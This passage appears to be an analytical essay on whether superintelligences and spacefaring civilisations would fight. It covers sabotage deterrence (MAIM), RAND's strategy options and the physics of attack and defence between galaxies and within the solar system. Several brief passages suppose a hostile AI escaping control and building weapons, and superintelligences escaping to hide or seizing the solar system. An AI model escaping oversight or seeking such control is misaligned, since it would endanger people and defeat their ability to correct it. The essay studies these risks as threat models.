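MAIM could help in the world of Trust, where the obstacle to a mutual pause is each side's fear that the other will cheat. Suppose a state that paused had a 50% chance of catching a cheating rival and cancelling its speed advantage through sabotage. The cheating state's chance of winning would fall from 82% to 66%, and the threshold for a mutual pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.6. Sabotage would then support an agreement already in both states' interests, which is less demanding than holding back a state determined to dominate.

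The model also makes a pause look more lasting than it would be. One of the two states always wins in the end, even if both pause, so a "pause" is a slower and safer race. With W at 1, the loser still ends up with nothing, so it would have the same reason to attack as before as its rival neared victory. The model leaves this out because the states choose only once. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

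### RAND's plan to keep several options open

RAND published a longer strategy in 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, too much is unknown for the United States to commit to one approach, so it should spend now on "Freedom of Action". That means investing in AI safety, learning to monitor AI projects and the chips they use at home and abroad, developing ways to verify agreements, modernising the security agencies and preparing emergency plans.

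RAND compares seven approaches that the United States might later adopt. One is a verified global moratorium. Another, called deterrence, is harsher than MAIM because the United States would halt its own most advanced work and use all its power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. The country could also seek dominance, develop superintelligence jointly with China, prepare society to live with advanced AI, or leave safety to competition between companies. If everything else failed, it would build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive.

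The choice depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether humans can coexist with it, whether states can agree on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether a state can suppress foreign or domestic projects. MAIM makes most sense if a decisive advantage and suppression are both possible, because states have much less reason to threaten sabotage if nobody can gain such an advantage, and the threat is not credible if suppression is impossible.

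Keeping options open seems sensible for a country that does not know which of these conditions hold, but it may not reassure rivals. Monitoring that would let the United States verify a moratorium would also help it choose targets. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly follows the approach that relies on competition, and compares it to improving a car's engine without fitting brakes or seatbelts.

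### A delay rather than a lasting arrangement

MAIM is probably only a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it should hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. It would have to stop every serious attempt, because one success could end it permanently. Suppose somebody made a secret attempt every two years and rivals had a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that none succeeded would be 59% after ten years and 12% after forty. These odds would probably get worse as software improved and more states learned to build advanced AI.

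An agreement could lengthen the delay. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, humanity postpones superintelligence until 2040 under "mutually assured compute destruction". All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This addresses the motive for preventive war more directly, since a state has less to fear from a rival that cannot pull far ahead. But the agreement would have to last more than a decade, and someone would still build a superintelligence at the end of it.

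The delay would be most useful if states spent it learning to align AI and inspect each other's projects. If they spent it quietly protecting their own data centres, the race could resume with nobody able to stop the leader by sabotage.

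## Why distance may favour the defender

Sabotage could at best delay the arrival of several superintelligences. Once they exist, they might still avoid war by moving far apart. An attacker in another galaxy would have to send its weapons across millions of light years and aim them using information millions of years old.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, works out what such a war might look like under known physics. In the scenario, one civilisation fills the Milky Way and another fills Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. They have similar resources, have nothing left to invent and distrust each other. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain. Wiblin retold the argument for 80,000 Hours in 2026, using mostly the same numbers. Some of those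 numbers are wrong, so it matters which ones the conclusion depends on.

### Warning time and targeting lag

Warning time is the time between the first possible sight of an attack and its arrival. Suppose an attacker at distance d launches a weapon that travels at a fraction β of the speed of light, c. Light from the launch reaches the defender after d/c, and the weapon arrives after d/(βc). The warning time is the difference:

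d(1/β − 1)/c

For a laser beam β is 1, so there is no warning at all.

Targeting lag is the age, when a shot arrives, of the information the attacker used to aim it. The attacker sees its target as it was d/c ago, and a laser beam takes another d/c to get there. The lag is therefore

2d/c

| Distance | Warning time at β = 0.9 | Targeting lag of a laser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | about 280,000 years | 5 million years |
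| 4.2 light years (the nearest star) | about 5.6 months | 8.4 years |
| 1.5 times the Earth–Sun distance | 83 seconds | 25 minutes |

Millidge and Wiblin give the first warning time as 250,000 years, which is slightly too low. Warning time depends heavily on the weapon's speed. At 99% of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda would give only about 25,000 years' warning.

These are also upper limits, because they assume that the defender notices the launch. A defender that first spots the projectile one light year away has about 41 days.

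### Lasers

Millidge's attacker has surrounded each star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light. It could fire lasers from all of them at once and deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across in the other galaxy. The beams would lose very little energy on the way because intergalactic space is almost empty.

They would spread, however. A beam of wavelength λ from a laser with an aperture (its effective width) of D makes a spot at distance L with a radius of

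r = 1.22λL/D

At a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300 km spot at Andromeda's distance needs an aperture of about 10¹¹ metres, roughly two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge expected thousands of kilometres to be enough. An unsigned physics critique of the essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, calls this estimate the essay's biggest mistake, but its answer of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres is at least a thousand times too large. An aperture of 10¹⁴ metres would produce a spot of about 300 metres.

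The time that Millidge and Wiblin both give for destroying Earth, microseconds, is also wrong. Breaking the planet apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a 10³⁵-watt beam delivers in two milliseconds. Microseconds would be about right for a beam with the power of a galaxy's entire starlight, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts at 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Neither correction would save a planet. With apertures of only 1,000 km, each beam would spread to a radius of about 29 million km. Beams with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts would still break up Earth in about half a day. The attacker could also fix the timing long in advance if the target were on a predictable orbit. The lasers would then not need to coordinate during the battle, which the critique says lasers all over a galaxy could not do because signals between them would take up to 100,000 years.

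A target that moves unpredictably is much safer. Millidge's defender takes the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which change course at random every few thousand years. Suppose one habitat changes its velocity by 1 km/s, less than a tenth of the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity. After 5 million years it could be 17 light years from where the attacker expects it. A 10³⁵-watt beam wide enough to cover every possible position would deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth, and even a beam using the galaxy's whole output would be weaker than that sunlight.

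The attacker would do better to sweep a narrow beam across the area, because a short burst can vaporise material that steady warming cannot. A year of sweeping at the galaxy's full output would boil away roughly a quarter of a metre of steel at every point in the area, which might well destroy the habitat. But at that rate, sweeping the whole face of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take about 9 million years. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) similarly concludes that most weapons on this scale fail because they cannot deliver enough energy to the target, however much the attacker can generate.

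### Projectiles near the speed of light

A projectile could survey the defender's galaxy with its own sensors during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, pick out a single habitat and steer towards it. At 90% of the speed of light, it would need no explosive, because the collision would release more energy than any bomb of the same mass.

The defender can make the projectile miss without destroying it, either by blinding its sensors or by pushing it further off course than its engines can correct. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly hit nothing else.

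According to the critique, this would probably take a lot of energy. Its example is a projectile of a million tonnes, one light-hour from a target 100 km across. The projectile will arrive in about 4,000 seconds, so the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second to make it miss. The critique estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules. The attacker used more than 10²⁶ joules to launch the projectile, about a million times as much.

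The example also favours the defender too much in assuming an early warning. If the defender's only sensors are at the target, it will see the projectile at one light-hour just 400 seconds before impact, and its laser beam will need half that time to reach the projectile. The push would then have to be about 20 times stronger. The defender would still have a very large advantage in energy, but the short warning shows why Millidge wants sensors far outside the galaxy. At one light year, a sideways speed of 3 millimetres per second would be enough to make the projectile miss, as long as it could not correct its course.

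Much therefore depends on whether the defender can detect the projectiles. An attacker could keep them cold and dark, send decoys, and have each projectile split into many small warheads near the end of its flight. A defender could build telescopes on an enormous scale and spread clouds of dust along the likely routes, so that anything passing through at high speed would glow. Millidge thinks the defender would probably detect the projectiles, because fast, solid objects are very unusual in intergalactic space.

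A surprise attack with both weapons would be especially hard to hide. For the projectiles and laser beams to arrive together, the attacker would have to launch the projectiles 280,000 years before firing the lasers. After firing the lasers, it would have to wait 5 million years to see what it had hit.

### Invasion fleets

To take over a galaxy rather than wreck it, an attacker has to land something there, and that means slowing down. Millidge's original objection was that a ship would have to carry its braking fuel with it. For a rocket with exhaust speed u, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

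((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(c/2u)

At 90% of the speed of light (β = 0.9), with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio is 19⁵, so each tonne that arrived would have needed about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel.

Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) describes a way around most of this obstacle. Its probes, meant for peacefully settling empty galaxies, brake with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas between galaxies and needs no fuel. Invaders could use the same method. A trillion 50-tonne probes travelling at 90% of the speed of light would have about as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives out in six months, a tiny fraction of the energy available to an actor with a whole galaxy.

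Each probe could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build weapons, so the defender would have to stop nearly all of them. If natural hazards destroyed 99.9% of the trillion probes and the defender then missed only one in a million of the rest, a thousand would still land. From inside the galaxy, these probes could aim at targets hundreds or thousands of light years away instead of millions.

Braking would still make the probes visible. A magnetic sail gives off radiation as it slows a probe, and braking could take hundreds or thousands of light years. If a probe averaged half the speed of light over the last 1,000 light years, the defender would have up to 1,000 years' warning. The defender would also have all its industry nearby, whereas the invaders' reinforcements would be millions of years away. Millidge expects an attacker to send invaders only after a long bombardment has damaged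 the defender's sensors.

The defender could also keep hidden weapons for a second strike, which would add the fear of retaliation to the other costs of attacking.

### What spreading out costs

A civilisation that scatters gives up some of its intelligence. Thinking requires the parts of a mind to exchange signals, and a compact mind can do this much faster. A signal can cross an Earth-sized computer and return in less than a tenth of a second. Between two habitats one light year apart, the round trip takes two years, more than 700 million times as long. A superintelligence spread across such habitats would be more like a society than a single mind, and its parts might develop different goals.

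Staying hard to find also means giving up some energy. A Dyson sphere uses a star efficiently, but it has to stay near the star, which makes it easy to find. The huge black hole at the centre of a galaxy is an even better power source and just as easy to find. Millidge's defender may use both, but has to treat them as expendable and keep its most important minds elsewhere.

An actor can't avoid these drawbacks by staying compact until it sees a threat, because a laser beam arrives without warning. Seeing the lasers beforehand wouldn't show that an attack was planned, since the same lasers can carry power around a galaxy in peacetime. An actor that trusted its neighbours could run larger and faster minds than one that didn't, and could limit the risk by keeping backups on unpredictable orbits.

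### Whether the conclusion survives

The critique lists nine objections, but its verdict is still that the conclusion is probably right. Some objections correct minor details. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, for example, but a black hole bends light around itself and can concentrate it on the far side. The critique also points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones. An attacker could tell from the heat that someone lived in the galaxy, but not where each habitat would be 5 million years later.

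The objection to assuming equal sides is more important. The assumption leaves open how far the attacker's resources could exceed the defender's before defence failed. But the critique's claim that it makes the result circular goes too far, because equal sides do not guarantee that defence wins. Fearon's two gunslingers are equals, and each still wants to shoot first.

Suppose defence takes a millionth of the resources that attack does, as in the example of the deflected projectile. The defender is then safe from a rival with a thousand times its resources, at least against that weapon. But by Ord's figures, a civilisation that uses all the light of the Sun has 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and one that uses a whole galaxy has 100 billion times as much. The larger civilisation would still outmatch the smaller one 100,000 to one after allowing for the defender's millionfold advantage. Millidge accepts that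 a young or careless civilisation could fall to a first strike.

The two sides have also finished inventing things, so neither can surprise the other with a new weapon. Actors that had recently left Earth would still be inventing things. They would also be much closer together, and Millidge thinks attack and defence are far more evenly matched between neighbouring stars. Gwern Branwen's *colder war* reaches the opposite conclusion to Millidge's. Some catastrophes might also spread through a whole galaxy, however widely its inhabitants had scattered.

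Within its assumptions, Millidge's argument holds up fairly well. The long targeting lag protects moving habitats from lasers, and deflecting a projectile takes far less energy than launching one. The argument is weakest on defence against invasion, since magnetic sails reduce the resources needed to send invaders and the defender must find almost all of them. A successful attacker would gain only one more galaxy, though one that wanted another civilisation destroyed for its own sake might still consider the attack worth the resources.

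### How expansion makes separation permanent

The expansion of the universe, which would cut a singleton off from its most distant colonies, will also eventually make attacks between most galaxies impossible. The space between distant galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate, which the standard theory attributes to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. Beyond a certain distance, new space appears faster than light can cross it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already passed this limit. Astronomers can see them as they were long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

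Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we can still influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe, and loses about three a year.

Gravity holds nearby galaxies together, so expansion separates groups of galaxies rather than single ones. In the long run, distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years, and light will be unable to cross a gap wider than about 17.3 billion light years. A group now 10 million light years away has to become about 1,700 times as distant to pass that limit, which takes nearly 11 doublings, or about 130 billion years. Ord estimates that even neighbouring groups will lose contact in roughly 150 billion years.

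After the final separation, no actor could attack another group, whatever weapons it had, and disasters could not spread between groups. Cosmic expansion also helps the defender before then, because it slows projectiles down. One launched at 90% of the speed of light would slow to about 72% by the time cosmic distances had doubled.

None of this would protect the Milky Way from Andromeda. Both belong to the Local Group, our group of about 55 galaxies, and they will eventually merge. The two sides in Millidge's war would therefore get closer together and have to rely on their defences for as long as both existed.

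For everyone else, the separation is permanent only if the expansion keeps accelerating, and it has become less certain that it will. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration continues today, but this does not settle whether it will last. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory.

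Dark energy may be getting weaker. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits recent measurements to a model in which dark energy comes from a field that changes over time. The model gives a 93.8% probability that the field's lowest possible energy is negative, in which case the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. That probability depends on the choice of model and on assumptions made before looking at the data, and in the best fit the lowest energy is not negative. The calculation doesn't estimate when a collapse would begin. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) describes a collapse as a remote possibility. If it happened, galaxies that had been moving apart would approach one another again, and warning times and targeting lags would shrink.

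### Whoever settles a galaxy first may keep it

If conquering a settled galaxy takes more resources than the galaxy would provide, then, as Wiblin puts it, "Whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it". Even a superintelligence that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would do better to use its own galaxy than to waste energy invading the next one.

Such a peace would also largely remove the commitment problem. If every galaxy has an owner and nobody has anything left to invent, the balance of power would hardly shift, so an actor would have little reason to attack now for fear of being weaker later.

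Arriving first secures a galaxy only if the actor then has time to fill it and build defences. Millidge's later essay suggests that this might take between a few million and tens of millions of years. Suppose two actors in the Milky Way send probes to Andromeda at the same moment, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 90%. The faster probe would arrive only about 250,000 years earlier, so most of the galaxy would still be unsettled when the slower one arrived. The two actors might divide the galaxy or fight over it. Millidge expects wars mainly in cases like this, early in a galaxy's settlement.

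Over longer distances, speed matters more than an early start. Over a billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion, the faster probe gains about 100 million years on the slower one, enough time to fill the target galaxy and prepare for the slower probe's arrival. An actor that launched better probes millions of years later could still win most of the distant galaxies.

Competition from rivals is a much stronger reason to settle space quickly than the physical loss from waiting. Ord estimates that a delay of ten million years would put only about 0.2% of the galaxies now within reach out of reach. But Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small craft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. It compares the result to "finders keepers", because if defence is strong enough, the groups with the most power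 when settlement begins could keep what they take indefinitely. An auction of star systems would have a similar effect, since the richest bidders would turn temporary wealth into permanent territory.

A lasting peace between galaxies could therefore make the period before settlement more dangerous. An actor that expected to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack before its rival's probes left. Both actors would still be in the solar system, where a projectile at 90% of the speed of light might give only 83 seconds' warning.

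## Where distance fails to protect

The superintelligences that might one day settle separate galaxies would all begin on Earth, whose position astronomers can calculate millions of years ahead. Wiblin notes that defenders have the advantage between galaxies only if their civilisation has already scattered. Humans still live on one planet and have nowhere else to go to avoid an attack.

Distant aliens are probably not the main danger. An array of telescopes in Andromeda about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun could pick out features a kilometre across on Earth. Earth has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, yet nobody has destroyed it. If the risk has been constant for a billion years, the chance of an attack in the next 1,000 years is around one in a million. This estimate may be too low, because nobody would be alive to make it if an attack had succeeded.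 It also leaves out rivals that come from Earth and so already know where it is.

### How protection shrinks at shorter range

Dodging works less well at shorter range. If a habitat changes its velocity by Δv just after the attacker last sees it, it can stray from its expected position by

r = 2dΔv/c

where d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. For a change of 1 km/s, the 17 light years calculated for a laser in Andromeda shrink to 1.8 times the Earth–Sun distance for a laser at the nearest star. The area to search grows with the square of the distance, so the attacker at the nearest star has about 350 billion times less of it.

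That attacker could sweep the whole area for a year with the output of a single star and boil away nearly a metre of steel at every point. An attacker in Andromeda using a whole galaxy's output would remove a quarter of a metre. If the defender had enough fuel to change its velocity by 10 km/s instead of 1, the loss to the nearer attacker would fall to about a centimetre. This fits Millidge's view that defence keeps a small advantage between neighbouring stars.

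Within the solar system, dodging hardly helps. If the target is 1.5 times the Earth–Sun distance away, the attacker's information about its position is only 25 minutes old when the beam arrives. In that time, a habitat accelerating at a hundredth of Earth's gravity would have moved about 110 km off its expected path. A beam with a thousandth of the Sun's power output could cover every possible position at once and vaporise a metre of steel in less than a hundredth of a second.

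Nobody can build such a beam yet, so distances within the solar system protect people better now than they might later. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says that a missile fired at Mars today would take months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are close by. Sandberg concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others.

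Humans who stayed on Earth would be in a worse position than most of their rivals. They could shelter deep underground but could not move the planet. A superintelligence could send copies of itself around the solar system fairly easily, since its copies need no air or food. It might then lose little if Earth were destroyed with everything the humans had. Wiblin thinks humans could put backups of their civilisation on random orbits within 1,000 years, but superintelligences might settle who controls the solar system long before that.

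### Whether the first industry in space could dominate

Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. An actor that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about 2 million times the power of all the sunlight falling on the planet. With enough collectors in the right orbits, it could also shade Earth.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how humans might lose such a contest if they put their defensive AI under police forces, armies or companies with no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped could then use the unclaimed resources to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or to push a large asteroid towards the planet. The essay concludes that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon that could be built from the rest. It applies the same rule to science, since a weapon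 the defenders had not discovered could be just as dangerous.

The value of a head start depends on how fast industry in space can copy itself. If it doubles every year, the rate Forethought estimated for industry just after AI reaches human level, a one-year lead makes the first mover only twice as large as a rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the first mover about 4,000 times as large. Forethought lists other advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material that never has to be launched from Earth. But an actor able to build self-replicating factories in space could probably build them on Earth too, and its rivals would have strong reasons to start at about the same time.

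One reader of the essay replied that an actor on Earth could cheaply wreck early construction. A giant laser needs a very wide, thin structure to focus its beam, and a small projectile might make that structure collapse. Governments already consider similar attacks. According to The Space Review, a Chinese presentation proposed cheap weapons that could shoot down Starlink satellites faster than SpaceX could launch replacements.

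This reply works best close to Earth and early on. Suppose the builder works in the asteroid belt, its industry doubles every six months, and a missile takes 18 months to get there. By the time the missile arrives, the target is eight times as large and may have defences. Early construction would also look much like asteroid mining or solar power generation. Like a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, the actor on Earth would have to attack while the evidence was still ambiguous. A builder that expected this would have reason to hide, to work farther out, or to attack first.

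The defenders could watch the whole solar system and stop any large project they had not approved, so they might not need to match everything a rival could build. This policing would protect Earth, but whoever did it would be close to a singleton.

### The case for striking first

Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* argues that a pre-emptive strike is almost guaranteed in space. Early in the Cold War, a first strike was tempting because an attacker could strike everywhere at once, each attack was devastating, nobody could stop the weapons, and the victim had too little warning to respond. Branwen thinks these conditions hold even more strongly in space, where attacks can come from any direction.

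The weapon Branwen has in mind is a thrown comet or asteroid, which would serve an attacker better than a warship. Telescopes can spot a ship from very far away, the ship has trouble getting rid of heat, and a planet can build much larger weapons than a ship can carry. Halley's Comet has a mass of 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ kg. A body of that mass hitting at 50 km/s would release about three quarters as much energy as the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

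Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids are slow, hard to hide and usable only once. A rock moving as fast as one of the fastest known asteroids would still take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Deflecting an asteroid away from Earth is also easier than aiming one at it, because the defender can push it onto any path that misses.

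Simple orbital mechanics supports this reply. To drop a comet on Earth from a circular orbit 40 times as far out as Earth's, an attacker would have to change the comet's speed by about 3.7 km/s and then wait about 46 years. To deflect it, a defender that noticed the comet ten years before impact would need to change the comet's speed by only about 2 centimetres per second.

Branwen answers that the attacker can put engines and lasers on the comet. The engines could undo each push, and the lasers could destroy whatever the defender sent. These weapons would only have to delay the defender until impact. Branwen admits it is unclear which side would have the advantage in such a duel but assumes the attacker would, so the essay's confident conclusion rests partly on a pessimistic assumption.

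Speed helps the attacker more than size. Branwen fears a moon travelling close to the speed of light, but accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half that speed would take the Sun's entire output for about 24,000 years. A rock less than 30 metres across would be enough, because at half the speed of light it would carry as much energy as the dinosaur-killing impact. An actor with a millionth of the Sun's output could supply that energy in under 20 minutes. If the rock were launched from the nearest star, defenders who saw the launch would have only about four years to find the rock and push it aside.

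### When the victim cannot tell who attacked

Deterrence might still prevent a first strike. *Colder Wars* suggests that each star system could hide a fleet in deep space to listen for a regular broadcast from home and retaliate if the broadcast stopped. But a broken transmitter could then start a war, and the fleet would need to know whom to attack.

After a nuclear explosion, investigators can trace the material to the country that made it, because isotope ratios differ slightly between producers. If an asteroid from the outer solar system hits Earth, chemical analysis will show only where it came from, not who sent it. An attacker could also steal a body from a second star system and throw it at a third, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong actor.

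As on Earth, an attacker has less to fear if it may escape blame. With the same values as before, if 20 suspects looked equally likely and the victim punished one at random, the attacker would need to be only 70% sure of success, instead of 95.9%.

The victim could threaten to punish every suspect, which would restore deterrence but give innocent actors a reason to disarm the victim first. Surveillance is a less dangerous remedy. Moving a large comet takes many years and a lot of energy, so an actor with good records of the sky could work out when the comet left its natural orbit and who was near it. Anonymous attacks, like surprise attacks, therefore depend on poor detection.

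### Where Branwen and Millidge disagree

Branwen and Millidge disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they imagine different wars. Branwen considers a defender living on a planet and an attacker who can be at a nearby star or already in the defender's system. Millidge considers an attacker in another galaxy and a defender scattered across moving habitats. Millidge agrees that planets are easy targets, so neither essay gives a civilisation still on Earth much reason to feel safe.

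Millidge and Branwen disagree mainly about detection. Millidge thinks a fast, solid object would stand out in the nearly empty space between galaxies. Branwen expects an attacker to blacken its asteroid with soot or hide among the roughly 70,000 bodies more than 100 km across in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune. Both could be right, since a solar system contains far more natural debris than intergalactic space. Soot would only partly disguise an asteroid, because a black asteroid still gives off heat. A superintelligence could probably keep track of 70,000 large bodies, but comets the size of Halley's are much smaller and far more numerous.

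A civilisation might therefore be vulnerable to a first strike while it lived on planets and fairly safe once it had scattered. This would make the move into space dangerous, because a rival that could destroy the civilisation beforehand would know it was about to lose the chance.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) popularised a bleaker picture, in which the universe is full of hidden civilisations that destroy any other they detect. None can be sure that a stranger is peaceful or will stay weak, and messages travel too slowly to build trust. The safest course is therefore to stay silent and attack first. Wiblin contrasts this with the peaceful patchwork of galaxies that should result if defence is much stronger than attack.

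The argument needs more than fear of strangers. Let q be the chance that a neighbour left alone would one day destroy the actor, e the chance that attacking would reveal the actor to a third party that then destroyed it, D the loss from being destroyed, and c the cost of the attack. If the attack is certain to work, shooting pays when

qD > eD + c

D is enormous compared with c, so the condition is roughly q > e. The actor should shoot only if sparing the neighbour is more likely to prove fatal than a shot is to give away the actor's position. The idea is therefore partly self-defeating, because the other hunters in the forest may see the shot.

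To succeed, the attack must also kill everyone. A single strike might destroy a civilisation confined to one planet, but one with hidden colonies would survive as an enemy with proof of the attacker's intentions. But the survivors would have to work out who attacked them, which is again the problem of attribution.

Hiding is harder than the story suggests. A civilisation that uses much of a star's energy gives off waste heat that others can see, and staying small enough to hide means giving up most of what it might have gained by expanding. Earth's long survival is some evidence that no hunters with good telescopes are nearby, though weaker if they attack only when they see signs of technology, which Earth has shown for just a few centuries.

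Superintelligences made on Earth would begin with detailed knowledge of one another, so they would not start in a dark forest. They could create one later if some of them escaped, hid among the outer planets and could no longer prove their intentions.

### Disasters that could spread through a galaxy

Dispersal protects a civilisation from an attack on any one place, but it might also greatly increase the number of actors able to start a disaster that spreads everywhere. In June 2025 Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that such a disaster is almost certain unless somebody can govern the whole galaxy.

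One danger is a self-replicating probe, which could build copies of itself from asteroids. The copies could spread from star to star and destroy every inhabited planet they found. Another danger is vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower-energy state. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but if it happened, it would create a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and tore apart all matter inside it.

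For each of ten such risks, Stone gives a rough probability that it is real and another that it could end a galactic civilisation. These are 100% and 75% for self-replicating machines, and 50% and 100% for vacuum decay. Multiplying the two probabilities for each risk, and treating the ten risks as independent, gives a 99.6% chance that at least one is both real and powerful enough. Much of that chance comes from self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and hostile aliens, which are dangerous mainly if attack is stronger than defence. Without those three, it is about 74%.

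Even a small risk per actor becomes large when there are many actors. Suppose a galaxy contains 100 million independent star systems, each with a one in a trillion chance per century of setting off such a disaster. The chance that at least one has done so passes 50% after about 690,000 years. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

The calculation assumes that the disaster is possible and that the star systems are independent. If physics forbids vacuum decay, no number of actors can cause it. If AIs with the same stable goals run every star system, the galaxy behaves more like one actor than 100 million.

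Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, was much less worried by the risks on Stone's list. Finnveden doubts that self-replicating machines could end an advanced civilisation, because it could probably find and destroy the machines' weapons before they became too powerful. Stone listed superintelligences and aliens because of an expectation that attack would be stronger than defence, but Finnveden's best guess is that defence is stronger. Finnveden does worry about social collapse and lost values, but such a failure need not spread everywhere.

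Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss, because no defence could stop the bubble. Finnveden pointed out that Stone's 50% came from a survey question about whether decay is possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden countered with a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, which physicists can describe but nobody could build, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg. This disproves Stone's general rule, but it doesn't show that nobody could cause vacuum decay.

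Finnveden also expects very capable AI to arrive well before interstellar settlement, in time to find solutions. AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop dangerous experiments. In the example above, monitors that prevented 999 of every 1,000 disasters would delay the 50% point from 690,000 years to about 690 million. A flaw shared by all the monitors would undo much of this benefit.

By 2026 Stone had become less certain, putting the probability that galaxy-ending risks are real and powerful enough at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Stone also expected physics to favour defence in space, and argued that disaster becomes inevitable only if actors are powerful, numerous and different in their goals. Stone looked for ways to prevent it. A galactic authority could limit how much energy each actor controlled, or settlers could install the same AI in every system. People might also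 live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them.

Most of these remedies give up some of the independence that dispersal was meant to provide. An authority strong enough to enforce an energy limit would be nearly a singleton, and could become corrupt or cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Very large distances offer more limited safety. Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem" on the largest scale, because the bubble could never reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries away too quickly.

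### Whether settling space would breed war

In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars, and that humanity should delay it for as long as possible. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), by John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the argument. Hobbes held that people without a common government fight for resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres thinks no government could keep the peace between the stars. Messages would take too long, settlers would evolve into species that couldn't understand one another, and new weapons would be too destructive for deterrence to work reliably. Trade and democracy sometimes keep the peace between countries, but distant colonies might have neither.

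According to Founders Pledge's summary of *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney expects Mars to gain military superiority over Earth long before its population comes close to Earth's. Settlers on Mars could bombard Earth without damaging their own planet. They would be closer to the asteroid belt and would depend on space technology for almost everything. Mars also has weaker gravity, so lifting a kilogram off it takes about a fifth of the energy needed on Earth. Settlements that are not on a planet would have a similar advantage over Mars.

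Founders Pledge accepts that Mars would have the advantage in a purely offensive arms race, but expects Earth to also invest in early warning and deflection. It also doubts that Martians would regard all of Earth as one enemy, since they might have allies there or want its resources intact. This is less reassuring if the actor on Mars is a superintelligence that needs neither allies nor Earth's resources.

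In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Milan Ćirković first argues that aggression and attachment to territory are products of natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve this way should lose them. That may end the fights for reputation that Hobbes describes, but not the fights out of fear, since in Fearon's account rational actors can go to war without any aggressive instincts.

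Ćirković is more persuasive about plunder. A defender could destroy whatever the invaders had come for, and even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, more than a billion would remain undefended and easier to take. Danaher adds that isolated colonies have little to fight over and little reason to care about neighbours 200 light years away. Both points apply to an actor that wants resources, but empty stars elsewhere will not reassure an actor that fears what its neighbour may become.

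Ćirković also mocks the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering all the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, roughly the energy the galaxy emits as starlight in 475,000 years. But the disasters Stone describes would not require anyone to supply this energy, because self-replicating machines would gather their own along the way and vacuum decay would sustain itself.

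Staying on Earth is also dangerous. Torres fears diversity, but Ćirković notes that people and machines could become just as diverse on Earth, where enemies are far easier to reach. If diversity inevitably led to war, the only remedy would be to suppress it everywhere, which Ćirković considers worse than the danger. Refusing to settle space would also leave it to any aliens who did settle it, and if Torres were right about the weapons, Earth would be an easy target for them.

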